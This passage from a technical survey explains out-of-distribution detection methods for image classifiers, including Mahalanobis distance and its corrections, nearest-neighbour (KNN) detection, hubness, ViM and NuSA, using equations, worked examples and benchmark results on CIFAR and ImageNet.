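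Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, tuned the same detector on SVHN and tested it on other OOD datasets. With CIFAR-10 as the training set, AUROC on LSUN was 86.1%, compared with 99.7% when they tuned on LSUN. With CIFAR-100, it was 43.4%, worse than random guessing, compared with 98.2% when they tuned on LSUN. The near-perfect scores of 2018 therefore depend heavily on knowing the kind of OOD image in advance. Müller and Hein (2025) note in *Mahalanobis++* that researchers have since moved to using only the penultimate features, which leaves no settings to tune.

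The multi-layer version does badly on the OpenOOD benchmark, which doesn't allow tuning on the test datasets. Guglielmo and Masana (2025), in *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection*, quote the benchmark's AUROC figures for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. The detector reaches 99.17% on MNIST but only 52.47% on Textures, and it averages 60.43% on near-OOD and 73.90% on far-OOD images. Guglielmo and Masana suspect that hidden-layer features are not Gaussian. Kamoi and Kobayashi's results suggest that the loss of tuning is at least part of the reason.

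But hidden layers do contain useful information. Guglielmo and Masana applied the energy formula to the activations of every layer in the same network, then used their knowledge of which pictures were OOD to pick the best hidden layer for each OOD set. The average AUROC was 90.25% on near-OOD pictures and 96.00% on far-OOD pictures, compared with 87.58% and 91.21% for energy computed from the logits. The hidden-layer figures are an upper limit, since a real detector could not choose its layer this way. In some layers, OOD pictures got the energies expected of familiar ones, so the researchers reversed the score for those layers, again knowing which pictures were OOD.

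No single layer was best for every kind of OOD picture. Guglielmo and Masana tried to avoid choosing one by collecting the energies of all layers into one list per picture and measuring the Mahalanobis distance between lists. This scored 93.32% on Textures, against 89.47% for the ordinary energy score, but only 63.73% on Places365, against 89.25%. Two other ways of combining the layers also did worse on average than the logits alone. The advantage of hidden layers doesn't hold for every network either. With a vision transformer, a network that processes a picture as a sequence of patches, even the best hidden layer reached only 79.38% on near-OOD pictures, against 90.91% for the logits.

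### Why the distance can work when its assumptions fail

Kamoi and Kobayashi doubted that all classes share one covariance. A classifier compares features with class weights by their direction, so they expected each class to stretch outwards from the origin along its own line. A shared covariance would then fit none of the classes well, so they asked why the Mahalanobis distance still works.

To answer this, they split the distance into separate directions. The covariance matrix has 512 perpendicular principal directions. If $\lambda_i$ is the variance in direction $i$ and $y_i$ is how far the picture lies from the class mean in that direction, then

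$$d^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{512}\frac{y_i^2}{\lambda_i}.$$

In the two-feature example, the variance is 9 along the diagonal where both features rise together and 1 across it. Both test points have $y^2 = 18$. Dividing by the variance gives 18/9 = 2 for the point along the diagonal and 18/1 = 18 for the point across it, so a deviation of the same size counts for more in a direction where the training pictures vary less.

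Kamoi and Kobayashi used the features of a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. A simple classifier was 94.1% accurate when given only the nine directions with the most variance, the same as with all 512. Given only the other 503, it was 20.5% accurate, compared with 10% for guessing. They then tested distances built from each group of directions on SVHN, along with a distance that ignores the classes and fits one Gaussian to all the training features.

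| Distance | AUROC on SVHN |
|---|---|
| Nearest class, all directions | 93.92 |
| Nearest class, directions 1–9 | 88.09 |
| Nearest class, directions 10–512 | 94.05 |
| One overall Gaussian, all directions | 93.92 |
| One overall Gaussian, directions 10–512 | 93.94 |
| Ordinary (Euclidean) distance | 89.33 |

The directions that carry little information about the class were enough to detect the house numbers, and using the class labels did not improve detection. This is partly because dividing by the variance makes each direction contribute 1 on average to a training picture's squared distance from its class mean, so the nine directions that matter for classification contribute only 9 of the total 512. If nine directions decide the label, good classification accuracy is also weaker evidence that the features are Gaussian, because it can't show that they are Gaussian in the other 503.

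If this account is right, Mahalanobis distance and output-based scores use different information, and combining them should help. When Kamoi and Kobayashi added ODIN's score to the multi-layer detector they had tuned on SVHN, its AUROC on LSUN rose from 86.1% to 98.4%.

### Near-OOD pictures and the relative distance

Kamoi and Kobayashi's conclusion holds for far-OOD pictures like house numbers but not for near-OOD ones, where the directions with little variance are much less useful. Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-100 and used CIFAR-10 as the OOD set. In the 120 directions with the most variance, the OOD pictures lay clearly further out than the ID pictures. In the remaining directions, the two groups had similar distances, which made up a large part of the total. AUROC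 was 74.98% with all directions and 79.72% with only the top 76. A single overall Gaussian gave 52.88%, close to guessing.

A simulation by Ren and colleagues shows how uninformative features can obscure a useful one. It uses two classes of points with 1,024 features, each with a standard deviation of 0.25. Only the first feature separates the classes, with means of −1 and 1. The OOD points have means of −3 and 3 in that feature and match the ID points in all the others. The 1,023 uninformative features add about 1,023 to every point's squared distance, with a standard deviation of about 45. The first feature adds about 1 for an ID point and 65 for an OOD point. This difference of 64 is not much larger than the random variation, so AUROC was only 83.13%, although the first feature alone separates ID from OOD points almost perfectly.

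Their solution, the relative Mahalanobis distance, subtracts the distance $d_0^2$ to one Gaussian fitted to all the training features without regard to class:

$$S_{\text{rel}}(x) = -\min_c\left[d_c^2(x) - d_0^2(x)\right].$$

In the simulation, the overall Gaussian is almost identical to the class Gaussians in the 1,023 uninformative features, so those features' contributions cancel. In the first feature, the overall Gaussian is much wider because it covers both classes. An OOD point's squared distance from its centre in that feature is therefore only about 8.5. The relative distance is then about 0 for ID points and 56 for OOD points, and AUROC rises to 100%.

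Up to a constant, the new score is twice the log-likelihood ratio $\log p_c(x) - \log p_0(x)$. This resembles the ideal detector that Li and colleagues describe, but uses the overall Gaussian in place of the unknown OOD distribution. The Gaussian is a rough substitute because it is fitted only to ID images.

The gains were smaller on real images. AUROC rose from 74.91% to 81.01% with CIFAR-100 as the training set and CIFAR-10 as OOD, compared with 80.14% for MSP. With the datasets swapped, it rose from 88.49% to 89.71%, compared with 89.27% for MSP. The correction therefore mainly brings Mahalanobis distance level with MSP, the simplest output-based score, on near-OOD images.

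The relative distance helped more with networks that were pre-trained on large general datasets but not fine-tuned on CIFAR-10. For CLIP, which was trained on captioned images, it raised AUROC on CIFAR-100 from 83.57% to 91.19%. For a vision transformer fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, it lowered AUROC slightly, from 99.87% to 98.82%. Ren and colleagues conjecture that fine-tuning removes most of the features that don't help to separate the classes, which leaves little for the relative distance to cancel.

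The subtraction can also remove useful information. Kamoi and Kobayashi detected house numbers through directions that carry little class information, where the class Gaussians and the overall Gaussian nearly coincide. Müller and Hein found that, averaged over 44 ImageNet networks, the relative distance lowered FPR95 on near-OOD pictures from 62.5% to 58.8% but raised it on far-OOD pictures from 29.1% to 30.5%.

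### Uneven feature lengths and Mahalanobis++

The Gaussian assumption also fails for the length of the feature vector, meaning its distance from the origin. The squared length is the sum of hundreds of squared features. Under a Gaussian, their random variations largely cancel, so feature vectors from one class should have similar lengths. Müller and Hein tested this on SwinV2-B, a transformer trained on ImageNet. When they sampled feature vectors from the fitted Gaussians, the lengths hardly varied within a class. The lengths of the real feature vectors varied far more, both within and between classes.

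Variation in feature length distorts the Mahalanobis score. In SwinV2-B, images with short features got small distances and images with long features got large ones, whether they were ID or OOD. Müller and Hein then rescaled the features of the OOD images and left the ID features unchanged. The detector rejected every OOD image when they doubled the length of the OOD features, and accepted every one when they halved it or set them to zero.

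A vector of zeros can pass as ID because ID pictures are also far from their class means. SwinV2-B has 1,024 features, so a training picture's squared distance from its class mean is 1,024 on average. The zero vector scores at least as well as an average training picture if its squared distance from at least one class mean is no larger than that. Black or single-colour pictures often produce weak activations, and therefore feature vectors close to zero. Müller and Hein suggest that this is why Mahalanobis detectors often accept such pictures, which should be easy to reject.

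Their correction, Mahalanobis++, divides every feature vector by its length before doing anything else:

$$\hat{x} = \frac{x}{\lVert x\rVert}.$$

Scaling feature vectors to unit length turns both (3, 4) and (6, 8) into (0.6, 0.8). The class means and covariance come from the rescaled training features, and the rest of the Mahalanobis method is unchanged. KNN rescales features in the same way but does not assume they follow a Gaussian distribution.

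Rescaling also makes the shared covariance more realistic. For SwinV2-B, a measure of how far each class's variances depart from the shared ones fell from 0.26 to 0.12. Results for a vision transformer trained with the augreg recipe are consistent with the diagnosis. Its feature lengths already varied little, and after rescaling the measure stayed at 0.05 and detection didn't improve.

The method discards any information in the length of a picture's features. Some earlier researchers found that OOD pictures have shorter features and used this to detect them. In the ImageNet networks that Müller and Hein examined, natural OOD pictures often had longer features than ID pictures, while artificial noise tended to have shorter ones. A rule based on length alone would therefore fail on one group or the other.

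They also tested eight networks trained on CIFAR-100. The table gives the share of OOD images accepted when the threshold is set to accept 95% of ID images, averaged over CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet, MNIST, SVHN, Textures and Places365.

| Network | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ |
|---|---|---|
| SwinV2-S | 40.10 | 26.01 |
| DeiT3-S | 41.99 | 31.72 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 52.48 | 42.69 |
| ViT-B/32 | 26.28 | 18.94 |
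| ViT-S/16 | 25.51 | 18.58 |
| ResNet-18 | 79.48 | 72.92 |
| ResNet-34 | 76.63 | 74.51 |
| ResNeXt-29 | 77.67 | 67.71 |
| Average | 52.52 | 44.13 |

Rescaling helped every network, by 2 to 14 percentage points. The average of 44.13% was lower than that of KNN (50.86%), ViM (51.30%) or MSP (62.10%), although KNN was slightly better on ResNet-34. The average gain of 8.4 points is slightly larger than the 7.6 points Müller and Hein report for their 44 ImageNet networks, although they describe the gains here as smaller than on ImageNet.

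The choice of network made a bigger difference than the rescaling. The first five networks in the table were pretrained on ImageNet, the source of the Tiny ImageNet pictures, so some of their advantage may come from having already learned about those objects. On ResNet-18, the design OpenOOD uses for CIFAR-10, Mahalanobis++ still accepted 73% of the OOD pictures, compared with 81% for MSP.

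## Distance to the nearest training pictures

Mahalanobis distance summarises each class by its mean and gives all classes the same spread. Sun and colleagues used the Henze–Zirkler test to check whether the features of each class follow a Gaussian distribution, and rejected this at the 5% level. With thousands of pictures per class, such a test can detect departures too small to matter for out-of-distribution detection. Still, the result gave them a reason to try a detector that doesn't assume the features follow any particular distribution. Their KNN detector stores the training features and measures how far a new picture's features lie from the closest ones.

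### The algorithm

For CIFAR-10 the detector works as follows:

1. Run the 50,000 training pictures through the network once, divide each feature vector by its length, and store the results.
2. Compute the new picture's features $x$ and scale them in the same way: $z = x/\lVert x\rVert$.
3. Measure the Euclidean distance from $z$ to every stored vector and sort the distances from smallest to largest. The $k$-th distance is $r_k(z)$.
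4. Use $S_{\text{KNN}}(x) = -r_k(z)$ as the score, and accept the picture if the score is at least $\lambda$.

The threshold $\lambda$ comes from ID pictures alone, as with the other detectors.

Suppose there are two features and three training pictures, at (6, 8), (8, 6) and (10, 0). Scaled to length one, they become (0.6, 0.8), (0.8, 0.6) and (1, 0). An ID test picture at (16, 12) becomes (0.8, 0.6), and its distances to the stored vectors are 0, 0.28 and 0.63. An OOD picture at (0, 2) becomes (0, 1), with distances of 0.63, 0.89 and 1.41. With $k = 2$, the score is the negative distance to the second-nearest stored vector, which is −0.28 for the ID picture and −0.89 for the OOD picture. Any threshold between these scores separates the two pictures.

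After scaling, only direction matters. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *OODD*, write the distance between two scaled vectors as

$$\lVert z_1 - z_2\rVert = \sqrt{2 - 2\cos\theta},$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between them. Ranking pictures by distance is therefore the same as ranking them by cosine similarity, which takes a single multiplication of matrices to compute.

A $k$ above 1 makes the detector less sensitive to stray training pictures. With $k = 1$, one mislabelled or odd training picture is enough to make everything near it look familiar, whereas at $k = 50$ a new picture looks familiar only if fifty training pictures lie near it.

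### A density estimate that assumes no shape

The distance $r_k$ also gives an estimate of how densely the ID features fill the space around a picture. If a vector has $m$ features, scaling puts it on the surface of a sphere, which has $m-1$ dimensions. A small patch of that surface with radius $r_k$ has an area proportional to $r_k^{m-1}$ and contains a share $k/n$ of the $n$ training pictures. Dividing the share by the area gives

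$$\hat{p}_{\text{in}}(z) = \frac{k}{c\,n\,r_k(z)^{m-1}},$$

where $c$ is a constant. A short distance to the $k$-th neighbour means a high density.

This formula does not require the features of a class to form any particular shape. Suppose the features of "truck" formed two clumps, one for front views and one for side views. The class mean would fall in the gap between them, and a Mahalanobis detector would give its best score to a picture whose features fell there. KNN would give that picture a low score because no training pictures would be nearby.

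The estimate needs a lot of data when there are many dimensions. Sun and colleagues cite a bound under which its average error shrinks at the rate of

$$\left(\frac{k}{n}\right)^{\frac{1}{m-1}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{k}}.$$

With $k = 50$, $n = 50{,}000$ and $m = 512$, the second term is 0.14 but the first is 0.99, and a million times more training pictures would only lower it to 0.96. The bound is therefore almost uninformative for a real network. If the features effectively varied in only ten directions, the first term would be about 0.5, which is still not small. However, a detector doesn't need an accurate density estimate, because it only has to put pictures in the right order.

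Sun and colleagues also prove a theorem that links KNN to the Bayes-optimal rule, the best possible decision for someone who knows both distributions. Let $\varepsilon$ be the share of test pictures that are OOD. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a picture is ID is

$$P(\text{ID}\mid z) = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,p_{\text{in}}(z)}{(1-\varepsilon)\,p_{\text{in}}(z) + \varepsilon\,p_{\text{out}}(z)},$$

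and the optimal rule accepts the picture if this is at least some value $\beta$. Since nobody knows $p_{\text{out}}$, the theorem assumes that OOD features are spread evenly over the region where ID density is low, and absent elsewhere:

$$p_{\text{out}}(z) = \begin{cases} c_0 & \text{if } p_{\text{in}}(z) < c_1,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Under this assumption, the probability of being ID rises with $p_{\text{in}}$ throughout the sparse region and is 1 in the dense region. The optimal rule then amounts to a threshold on ID density. Replacing the true density with the KNN estimate turns it into a threshold on $r_k$:

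$$\lambda = -\left(\frac{(1-\beta)(1-\varepsilon)\,k}{\beta\,\varepsilon\,c\,n\,\hat{c}_0}\right)^{\frac{1}{m-1}},$$

where $\hat{c}_0$ is the estimate of $c_0$. With this $\lambda$, KNN makes exactly the same decisions as the Bayes rule does with the estimated densities.

The theorem concerns the Bayes rule with estimated densities, so KNN matches the true optimum only as far as its density estimate is accurate. Any other density estimate, including a Gaussian one, would satisfy a theorem of the same form, so the result gives no reason to prefer KNN to Mahalanobis distance. The case for KNN depends on its density estimate being more realistic than the Gaussian one.

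The assumption that OOD data spread evenly over the empty parts of feature space is also doubtful for near-OOD pictures. Pictures of buses, for example, are more likely to gather near the trucks. Li and colleagues' objection to density scores then applies to KNN as well.

### Choosing k, scaling and subsampling

Sun and colleagues used validation data to select $k$ from ten values between 1 and 5,000. They chose 50 for CIFAR-10, 200 for CIFAR-100 and 1,000 for ImageNet. Fifty neighbours are 1% of the training pictures in a CIFAR-10 class, but 200 are 40% of the 500 in a CIFAR-100 class.

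The other design choices were tested on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet with a contrastive loss, which pulls pictures of the same class together in feature space. Scaling the features to length one made the largest difference, lowering FPR95 (here the share of OOD pictures accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of in-distribution pictures) by 61.05 percentage points. The scaled version averaged 38.47%, so the unscaled version must have averaged about 99.5%, which is worse than the 95% expected from random guessing.

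A result worse than guessing means raw distances tend to be larger for ID pictures than for OOD pictures. Sun and colleagues trace this to the lengths of the features. ID features tend to be longer than OOD features, and distances between long vectors can be large even when their directions are similar. In the two-feature example, the ID picture at (16, 12) has the same direction as a training picture, but its second-nearest training picture is 10.8 units away before scaling. The OOD picture at (0, 2) points in a direction that no training picture has, yet its second-nearest is only 8.9 units away, because a vector close to the origin isn't very far from any of the training pictures.

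Scaling removes this error but, as in Mahalanobis++, also discards any information in the length. The 61-point gain comes from a single network, and the gain on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network could be much smaller.

Averaging the distances to the $k$ nearest neighbours worked about as well as using the $k$-th distance alone. The penultimate features worked better on every OOD set than the output of the projection head. The projection head is a small network that contrastive training adds after the penultimate layer, and it reduces the features to 128 numbers.

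The detector also doesn't need all the training pictures. With a random 1% of the ImageNet training features and $k$ reduced from 1,000 to 10, average FPR95 was 39.18%, compared with 38.47% using all the features. With an ordinarily trained network, it was 54.32% compared with 54.68%. Reducing $k$ in proportion to the number of features keeps the neighbourhood about the same size. But 1% of ImageNet is still almost 13,000 pictures, compared with only 500 for CIFAR-10.

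Later papers don't all use the same version of KNN. *MahaVar* (2026) uses a random 1% of the training set throughout, which is 500 images for CIFAR-10, where it sets $k = 3$. That is 0.6% of the stored features, six times the share that Sun and colleagues used. *Catalyst* (2026) describes KNN as the average distance to the $k$ nearest neighbours and doesn't mention scaling. The averaging should make little difference, but a baseline without scaling could be far weaker than the original detector.

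### What contrastive training changes

KNN can only work well if the network places ID pictures close together and OOD pictures elsewhere. Ordinary cross-entropy training only requires the last layer to give the correct class the highest logit, so the features of a class can still spread over a wide region. Supervised contrastive training compares pictures with one another, pulling features of the same class together and pushing those of different classes apart.

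Sun and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 in each way. They call the detector KNN+ when it uses the contrastive network. They also used that network to test SSD+, which fits one Gaussian to each class and uses Mahalanobis distance. The table gives FPR95 with ID pictures as the positive class.

| OOD pictures | KNN, ordinary training | SSD+, contrastive training | KNN+, contrastive training |
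|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 27.97 | 1.51 | 2.42 |
| LSUN, cropped | 18.50 | 6.09 | 1.78 |
| iSUN | 24.68 | 33.60 | 20.06 |
| Textures | 26.74 | 12.98 | 8.09 |
| Places365 | 47.84 | 28.41 | 23.02 |
| Average | 29.15 | 16.52 | 11.07 |

The change in training lowered KNN's average by 18 points, over three times the gap between KNN+ and SSD+. Classification accuracy also improved, from 94.21% to 95.07%. The contrastive loss may not account for all of the improvement, because the contrastive network trained for 500 passes through the data and the ordinary one for only 100. KNN+ is also not a purely post-hoc detector, since it requires a classifier trained with this loss.

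KNN+ and SSD+ can be compared more directly because both use the same features. KNN+ was better on every set except SVHN. With a DenseNet, KNN+ averaged 12.16% and SSD+ 16.21%, so the advantage isn't specific to one network design. With CIFAR-100 as the OOD set, KNN+ accepted 38.83% of the pictures and SSD+ 45.50%. Even with contrastive training, near-OOD pictures are therefore much harder to detect than the far-OOD ones in the table.

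Dropping the Gaussian assumption isn't enough by itself. Sun and colleagues ran five older anomaly detectors on the contrastive features, and the best of them had an average FPR95 of 37.26%. One of the five, the local outlier factor, is closely related to KNN but adjusts for some regions being denser than others. It does this by comparing the distance from a picture to its neighbours with the distances from those neighbours to their own neighbours. Its average FPR95 was 40.06%, so the adjustment seems to hurt here. That makes some sense, because a picture in a sparse region is suspicious even if its neighbours are just as isolated.

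### Storage and search time

KNN has to keep the training features as long as the detector is in use. For CIFAR-10 that means 50,000 × 512 numbers, or about 100 megabytes at the usual four bytes each, while the means and covariance matrix of a Mahalanobis detector take about one megabyte. ImageNet has 1.28 million training pictures and a ResNet-50 gives each 2,048 features, so the full store takes about 10 gigabytes. Keeping 1% reduces this to about 100 megabytes.

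The search takes time as well. On ImageNet, Sun and colleagues measured 7.04 milliseconds per picture for MSP and 10.31 for KNN with the full training set, including the time to run the network. With 1% of the features, KNN was as fast as MSP. Mahalanobis distance took 35.83 milliseconds, probably because it requires distances to a thousand class means in 2,048 dimensions. *COMBOOD* (2026) also found that a nearest-neighbour detector was faster and more accurate than a Mahalanobis one on penultimate features.

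Yang, Zhu and colleagues timed only the step from features to scores, which makes the search look slower by comparison. For CIFAR-10, maximum logit took 1.20 seconds and KNN took 9.61. Their own detector took 3.98 seconds, even though it requires more computation, because it computes cosine similarities on a graphics processor. KNN's speed therefore depends mostly on the software and the number of stored features.

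### High dimensions and hubs

A point's nearest neighbours can be far away when there are hundreds of features. Ghosal, Sun and Li (2023), in *How to Overcome Curse-of-Dimensionality for Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, give the example of 50,000 points scattered evenly in a cube with 2,048 dimensions. A smaller cube that contains ten of them needs sides 99.58% as long as the full cube's, so the neighbourhood covers nearly the whole range of every feature. The difference between the distances to the nearest and farthest points is then small relative to the distances themselves.

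KNN can work better if the network is trained so that each logit uses only the features that contribute most to it. With a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, this lowered KNN's FPR95 from 18.50% to 14.99% on far-OOD pictures and from 58.34% to 50.10% on near-OOD ones. Keeping too few features hurts detection, because it removes information that separates ID from OOD pictures. Like contrastive training, this method requires training a new network.

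A different problem is hubness, which Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010) studied in *Hubs in Space*. They count how many times each point appears among the $k$ nearest neighbours of the others. The average count is always $k$, but in high dimensions a few points, called hubs, appear very often, while others, called antihubs, appear rarely or never. For 10,000 points drawn from a normal distribution and $k = 5$, the skewness of the counts (a measure of lopsidedness, zero for a symmetric distribution) rose from 0.1 in 3 dimensions to 2.1 in 20 and 19.2 in 100.

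Hubs arise because some points lie nearer the centre of the data and are therefore generally closer to the other points. This effect grows with the number of dimensions. In data with several clusters, hubs tend to lie near the cluster centres and antihubs on the outskirts.

The main concern for a KNN detector is that an ID picture can lie far from all its neighbours merely because the space has many dimensions, and the detector would then flag it. Radovanović and colleagues call such points "artificial" outliers. In their simulation of uniformly distributed points with no real outliers, the gap between the highest and lowest distance to the fifth neighbour grew with the number of dimensions. They therefore dispute the usual worry that all points become equally distant. However, the gap can still shrink relative to the distances, even if it grows in absolute terms. A detector that only ranks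 pictures can still use small relative differences, but because of hubness, some of those differences are unrelated to whether a picture is OOD.

Two things may limit the damage in practice. First, hubness depends more on the data's intrinsic dimension, the number of directions in which the data vary, than on the number of features. Across 50 real datasets, hubness had a correlation of 0.80 with intrinsic dimension and 0.62 with the number of features. Second, scaling the feature vectors to length one may help. When Radovanović and colleagues used cosine distance on the normally distributed data, the strong skew disappeared, presumably because no direction is more central than another when the points surround the origin evenly. But features that form ten class clusters don't surround the origin evenly, so scaling probably doesn't remove all the hubs from a CIFAR-10 network.

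*scikit-hubness* (2019) is a software library for measuring and reducing hubness. *GICDM* (2026) treats hubness as a current problem in evaluating image generators, where common measures also rely on nearest neighbours.

### Later variants

Several newer methods keep the nearest-neighbour search but change the features it uses. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Bank Enhancement for Distance-based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, argue that a few extreme training features lie so far from the rest that near-OOD pictures end up close to them. For each feature, they set a cut-off at a fixed percentile of the training values' distances from their mean, then move any stored value beyond the cut-off back to it. On ImageNet this lowered KNN's FPR95 for near-OOD pictures by 5.65 points without harming far-OOD detection. ReAct, an earlier method by Sun and colleagues, limits unusually high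 activations. It lowered the average FPR95 of KNN+ on ImageNet from 38.47% to 26.45%.

NNGuide also uses the classifier's outputs. It multiplies a picture's energy score by its average cosine similarity to its nearest neighbours, giving more weight to neighbours with high energy scores. According to Liu, Wu and colleagues, NNGuide does better than KNN on near-OOD pictures but worse on far-OOD ones.

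OODD, the 2025 method of Yang, Zhu and colleagues, also learns from the test pictures as they arrive. It keeps one store of ID features, taken from the training crops that the classifier is most confident about, and another of likely OOD features. For CIFAR-10 the second store has room for 128 test pictures. A new picture enters if it looks less familiar than the most familiar one already there, which it replaces when the store is full. The final score is

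$$S_{\text{OODD}} = \cos_{\text{ID}} - \cos_{\text{OOD}},$$

where each term is the picture's fifth-highest cosine similarity to the features in that store. To avoid erratic scores at the start, the method fills the OOD store with low-confidence crops of training pictures, such as patches of background.

The subtraction gives the detector a rough estimate of where OOD features lie, which plain KNN lacks. The detector can then reject a region that OOD pictures often fall into, even if some training pictures are nearby. On the OpenOOD test for CIFAR-10, average AUROC rose from 92.96% to 95.77% on far-OOD pictures. On near-OOD pictures, it rose only from 90.64% to 90.96%, and FPR95 worsened slightly, from 34.01% to 36.01%. Near-OOD pictures overlap more with ID pictures, so the detector collects the right examples less reliably.

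These gains depend on what the detector has seen before. With CIFAR-100 as the training set, the researchers presented Textures, Places365 and SVHN one after another in different orders. AUROC on Places365 was 85.16% when it came first but 80.19% when it came last, only slightly above the 79.43% without the OOD store. By then the store presumably held mostly house numbers and textures. The method also gained less from very large stores, which fill up with ID pictures. A small store could fill up with them too if the system rarely receives OOD pictures. Because the store keeps changing, the same picture can get different scores on different days, so a threshold that accepts 95% of ID pictures at the start may later accept a different share.

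## ViM: adding the feature residual to the energy score

Virtual-logit matching (ViM) combines output-based and feature-based detection. It takes the energy score, which is computed from the logits, and subtracts a penalty for features that lie outside the directions typical of training images. Wang and colleagues designed it after finding that feature-based scores did best on some OOD datasets and output-based scores on others, even with the same network.

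### From features to a virtual logit

With ten classes and 512 penultimate features, as in a CIFAR-10 network, the method works as follows:

1. Shift the features so that the constants $b$ drop out of the logits. The new origin is $o = -W^{+}b$, where $W^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $W$ (a substitute for the inverse when a matrix isn't square). Each feature vector $x$ becomes $x' = x - o$, and the logits are now simply $Wx'$.
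2. Stack the shifted features of the training pictures as the rows of a table $X$ and compute $X^\top X$. The $D$ eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues span the principal subspace, the directions that hold most of the size of the training features.
3. Put the other $512 - D$ eigenvectors into the columns of a matrix $R$. The residual is the part of $x'$ that lies along them, and its length is $r(x) = \lVert R^\top x'\rVert$.
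4. Compute one constant from the training pictures:

$$\alpha = \frac{\text{average maximum logit}}{\text{average residual length}}.$$

5. Treat $l_0 = \alpha\, r(x)$ as the logit of an eleventh class, "OOD", and compute its softmax probability:

$$\text{ViM}(x) = \frac{e^{l_0}}{\sum_{j=1}^{10} e^{l_j} + e^{l_0}}.$$

A high probability suggests that the picture is OOD. The shift in the first step leaves every logit unchanged. It moves the origin to a point where all ten logits are zero, and the principal subspace passes through that point.

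The constant $\alpha$ is needed because softmax is sensitive to scale. If the residuals averaged 0.5 and the maximum logits averaged 10, an unscaled residual would give the OOD class a probability below 0.01% for a typical image, and the ranking would depend almost entirely on the ordinary logits. Multiplying the residual by $\alpha = 20$ makes the virtual logit as large, on average, as the maximum logit.

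### The energy score inside ViM

Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax formula by $e^{l_0}$ gives

$$\text{ViM}(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,S_{\text{energy}}(x) - \alpha r(x)}}.$$

This probability always falls when the exponent rises, so the exponent ranks pictures in exactly the same way, with high values now meaning familiar:

$$S_{\text{ViM}}(x) = S_{\text{energy}}(x) - \alpha\, r(x).$$

Suppose the maximum logits of the training pictures average 10 and their residuals average 2, so that $\alpha = 5$:

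| Picture | Energy score | Residual | Virtual logit | $S_{\text{ViM}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical truck | 10 | 2 | 10 | 0 |
| Bottle with the logits of a truck | 10 | 4 | 20 | −10 |
| Handwritten 7 with low logits | 4 | 2 | 10 | −6 |
| Bottle with very high logits | 20 | 4 | 20 | 0 |

A threshold of −5 rejects the first bottle because of its residual and the 7 because of its low energy. Either term can therefore flag a picture when the other term looks normal. But the terms can also cancel, as they do for the second bottle, which gets the same score as the truck.

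The threshold still has to come from the scores of ID pictures, because the softmax probability doesn't estimate the chance that a picture is OOD. On the training pictures, the virtual logit and the maximum logit have the same average, and with ten classes the energy score exceeds the maximum logit by at most 2.3. The average $S_{\text{ViM}}$ is therefore between 0 and 2.3. A score of 0 corresponds to a probability of 50%, so a typical truck can have a 50% "probability" of being OOD.

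### How large the principal subspace should be

Wang and colleagues used $D = 1{,}000$ for networks with more than 1,500 features and $D = 512$ for the others. $D = 512$ can't work for a ResNet-18 with 512 features, because the principal subspace would fill the whole feature space and every residual would be zero.

Their general advice is more useful here. They call the number of classes, 10 for CIFAR-10, a natural choice. For networks that may have fewer features than classes, they suggest between a third and two thirds of the number of features. For 512 features, that is 171 to 341, with 256 in the middle.

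With $D = 10$, the residual covers nearly the same directions that Kamoi and Kobayashi found sufficient to detect house numbers. However, Mahalanobis distance divides the deviation in each direction by the variance there, whereas the residual weights all the remaining directions equally. Suppose training features typically have a size of 1 in one remaining direction and 0.1 in another. A value of 0.5 in the second direction is highly unusual, but it adds only 0.25 to the squared residual, while the first direction adds about 1 for an ordinary picture. A larger $D$ would move the first direction into the principal subspace and make the unusual value easier to notice, but the residual would then miss anything unusual in the first direction.

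Performance changed little over a wide range of $D$ on the two ImageNet networks that Wang and colleagues tested. They also suggest tuning $D$ on held-out OOD images, if available.

### The residual and the null space

An earlier score, NuSA (null space analysis), also uses information that the logits lack. Cook, Zare and Gader (2020), in *Outlier Detection through Null Space Analysis of Neural Networks*, start from the directions $z$ for which $Wz = 0$, which don't affect the logits. As an example, they add noise from a null space to a picture, which then looks nothing like the original but produces the same output.

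NuSA measures how much of a feature vector lies in the directions that do affect the logits:

$$\text{NuSA}(x) = \frac{\lVert Px\rVert}{\lVert x\rVert}, \qquad P = W^\top (WW^\top)^{-1}W.$$

A value of 1 means that the whole vector affects the logits, and a low value suggests OOD.

The null space depends only on the weights, while the principal subspace depends on where the training features lie. Suppose the classifier uses only the first of three features, and the training pictures vary in the first two but hardly at all in the third. A picture with features (4, 3, 0) is ordinary, and one with features (4, 0, 3) is strange. NuSA gives both a value of 4/5. With $D = 2$, the residual is 0 for the first and 3 for the second.

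NuSA wasn't originally a post-hoc detector, because Cook and colleagues add the ratio to the training loss. Their printed formula probably contains a sign error, since it would lower the ratio for training pictures, while the test treats low ratios as a sign of outliers. They trained small networks on some of the CIFAR-10 classes and used the others as outliers. With five known classes, averaged over all 252 ways of choosing them, NuSA did better than several standard outlier detectors but worse than nearest-neighbour distance and the local outlier factor. The features came from a network that had already learned all ten classes, so none of the outlier classes was completely new to it.

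Wang and colleagues computed NuSA without retraining, on the same ImageNet network they used to develop ViM. NuSA's AUROC on Textures was 95.50%, compared with 97.66% for the residual alone. The residual was also better on iNaturalist, a collection of species photographs.

### The original experiments

The main test of ViM used BiT, a ResNet variant trained on ImageNet-1K. The four OOD sets were Textures, iNaturalist, OpenImage-O (17,632 varied photographs that people had checked for ImageNet objects) and ImageNet-O (pictures selected to be hard for detectors). The table shows AUROC for each of ViM's two terms, their combination, and Mahalanobis distance, which had the highest average of the eight baselines.

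| Score | OpenImage-O | Textures | iNaturalist | ImageNet-O | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 84.77 | 81.09 | 84.47 | 63.59 | 78.48 |
| Residual | 80.58 | 97.66 | 76.76 | 81.57 | 84.14 |
| Mahalanobis | 83.10 | 97.33 | 85.70 | 80.37 | 86.62 |
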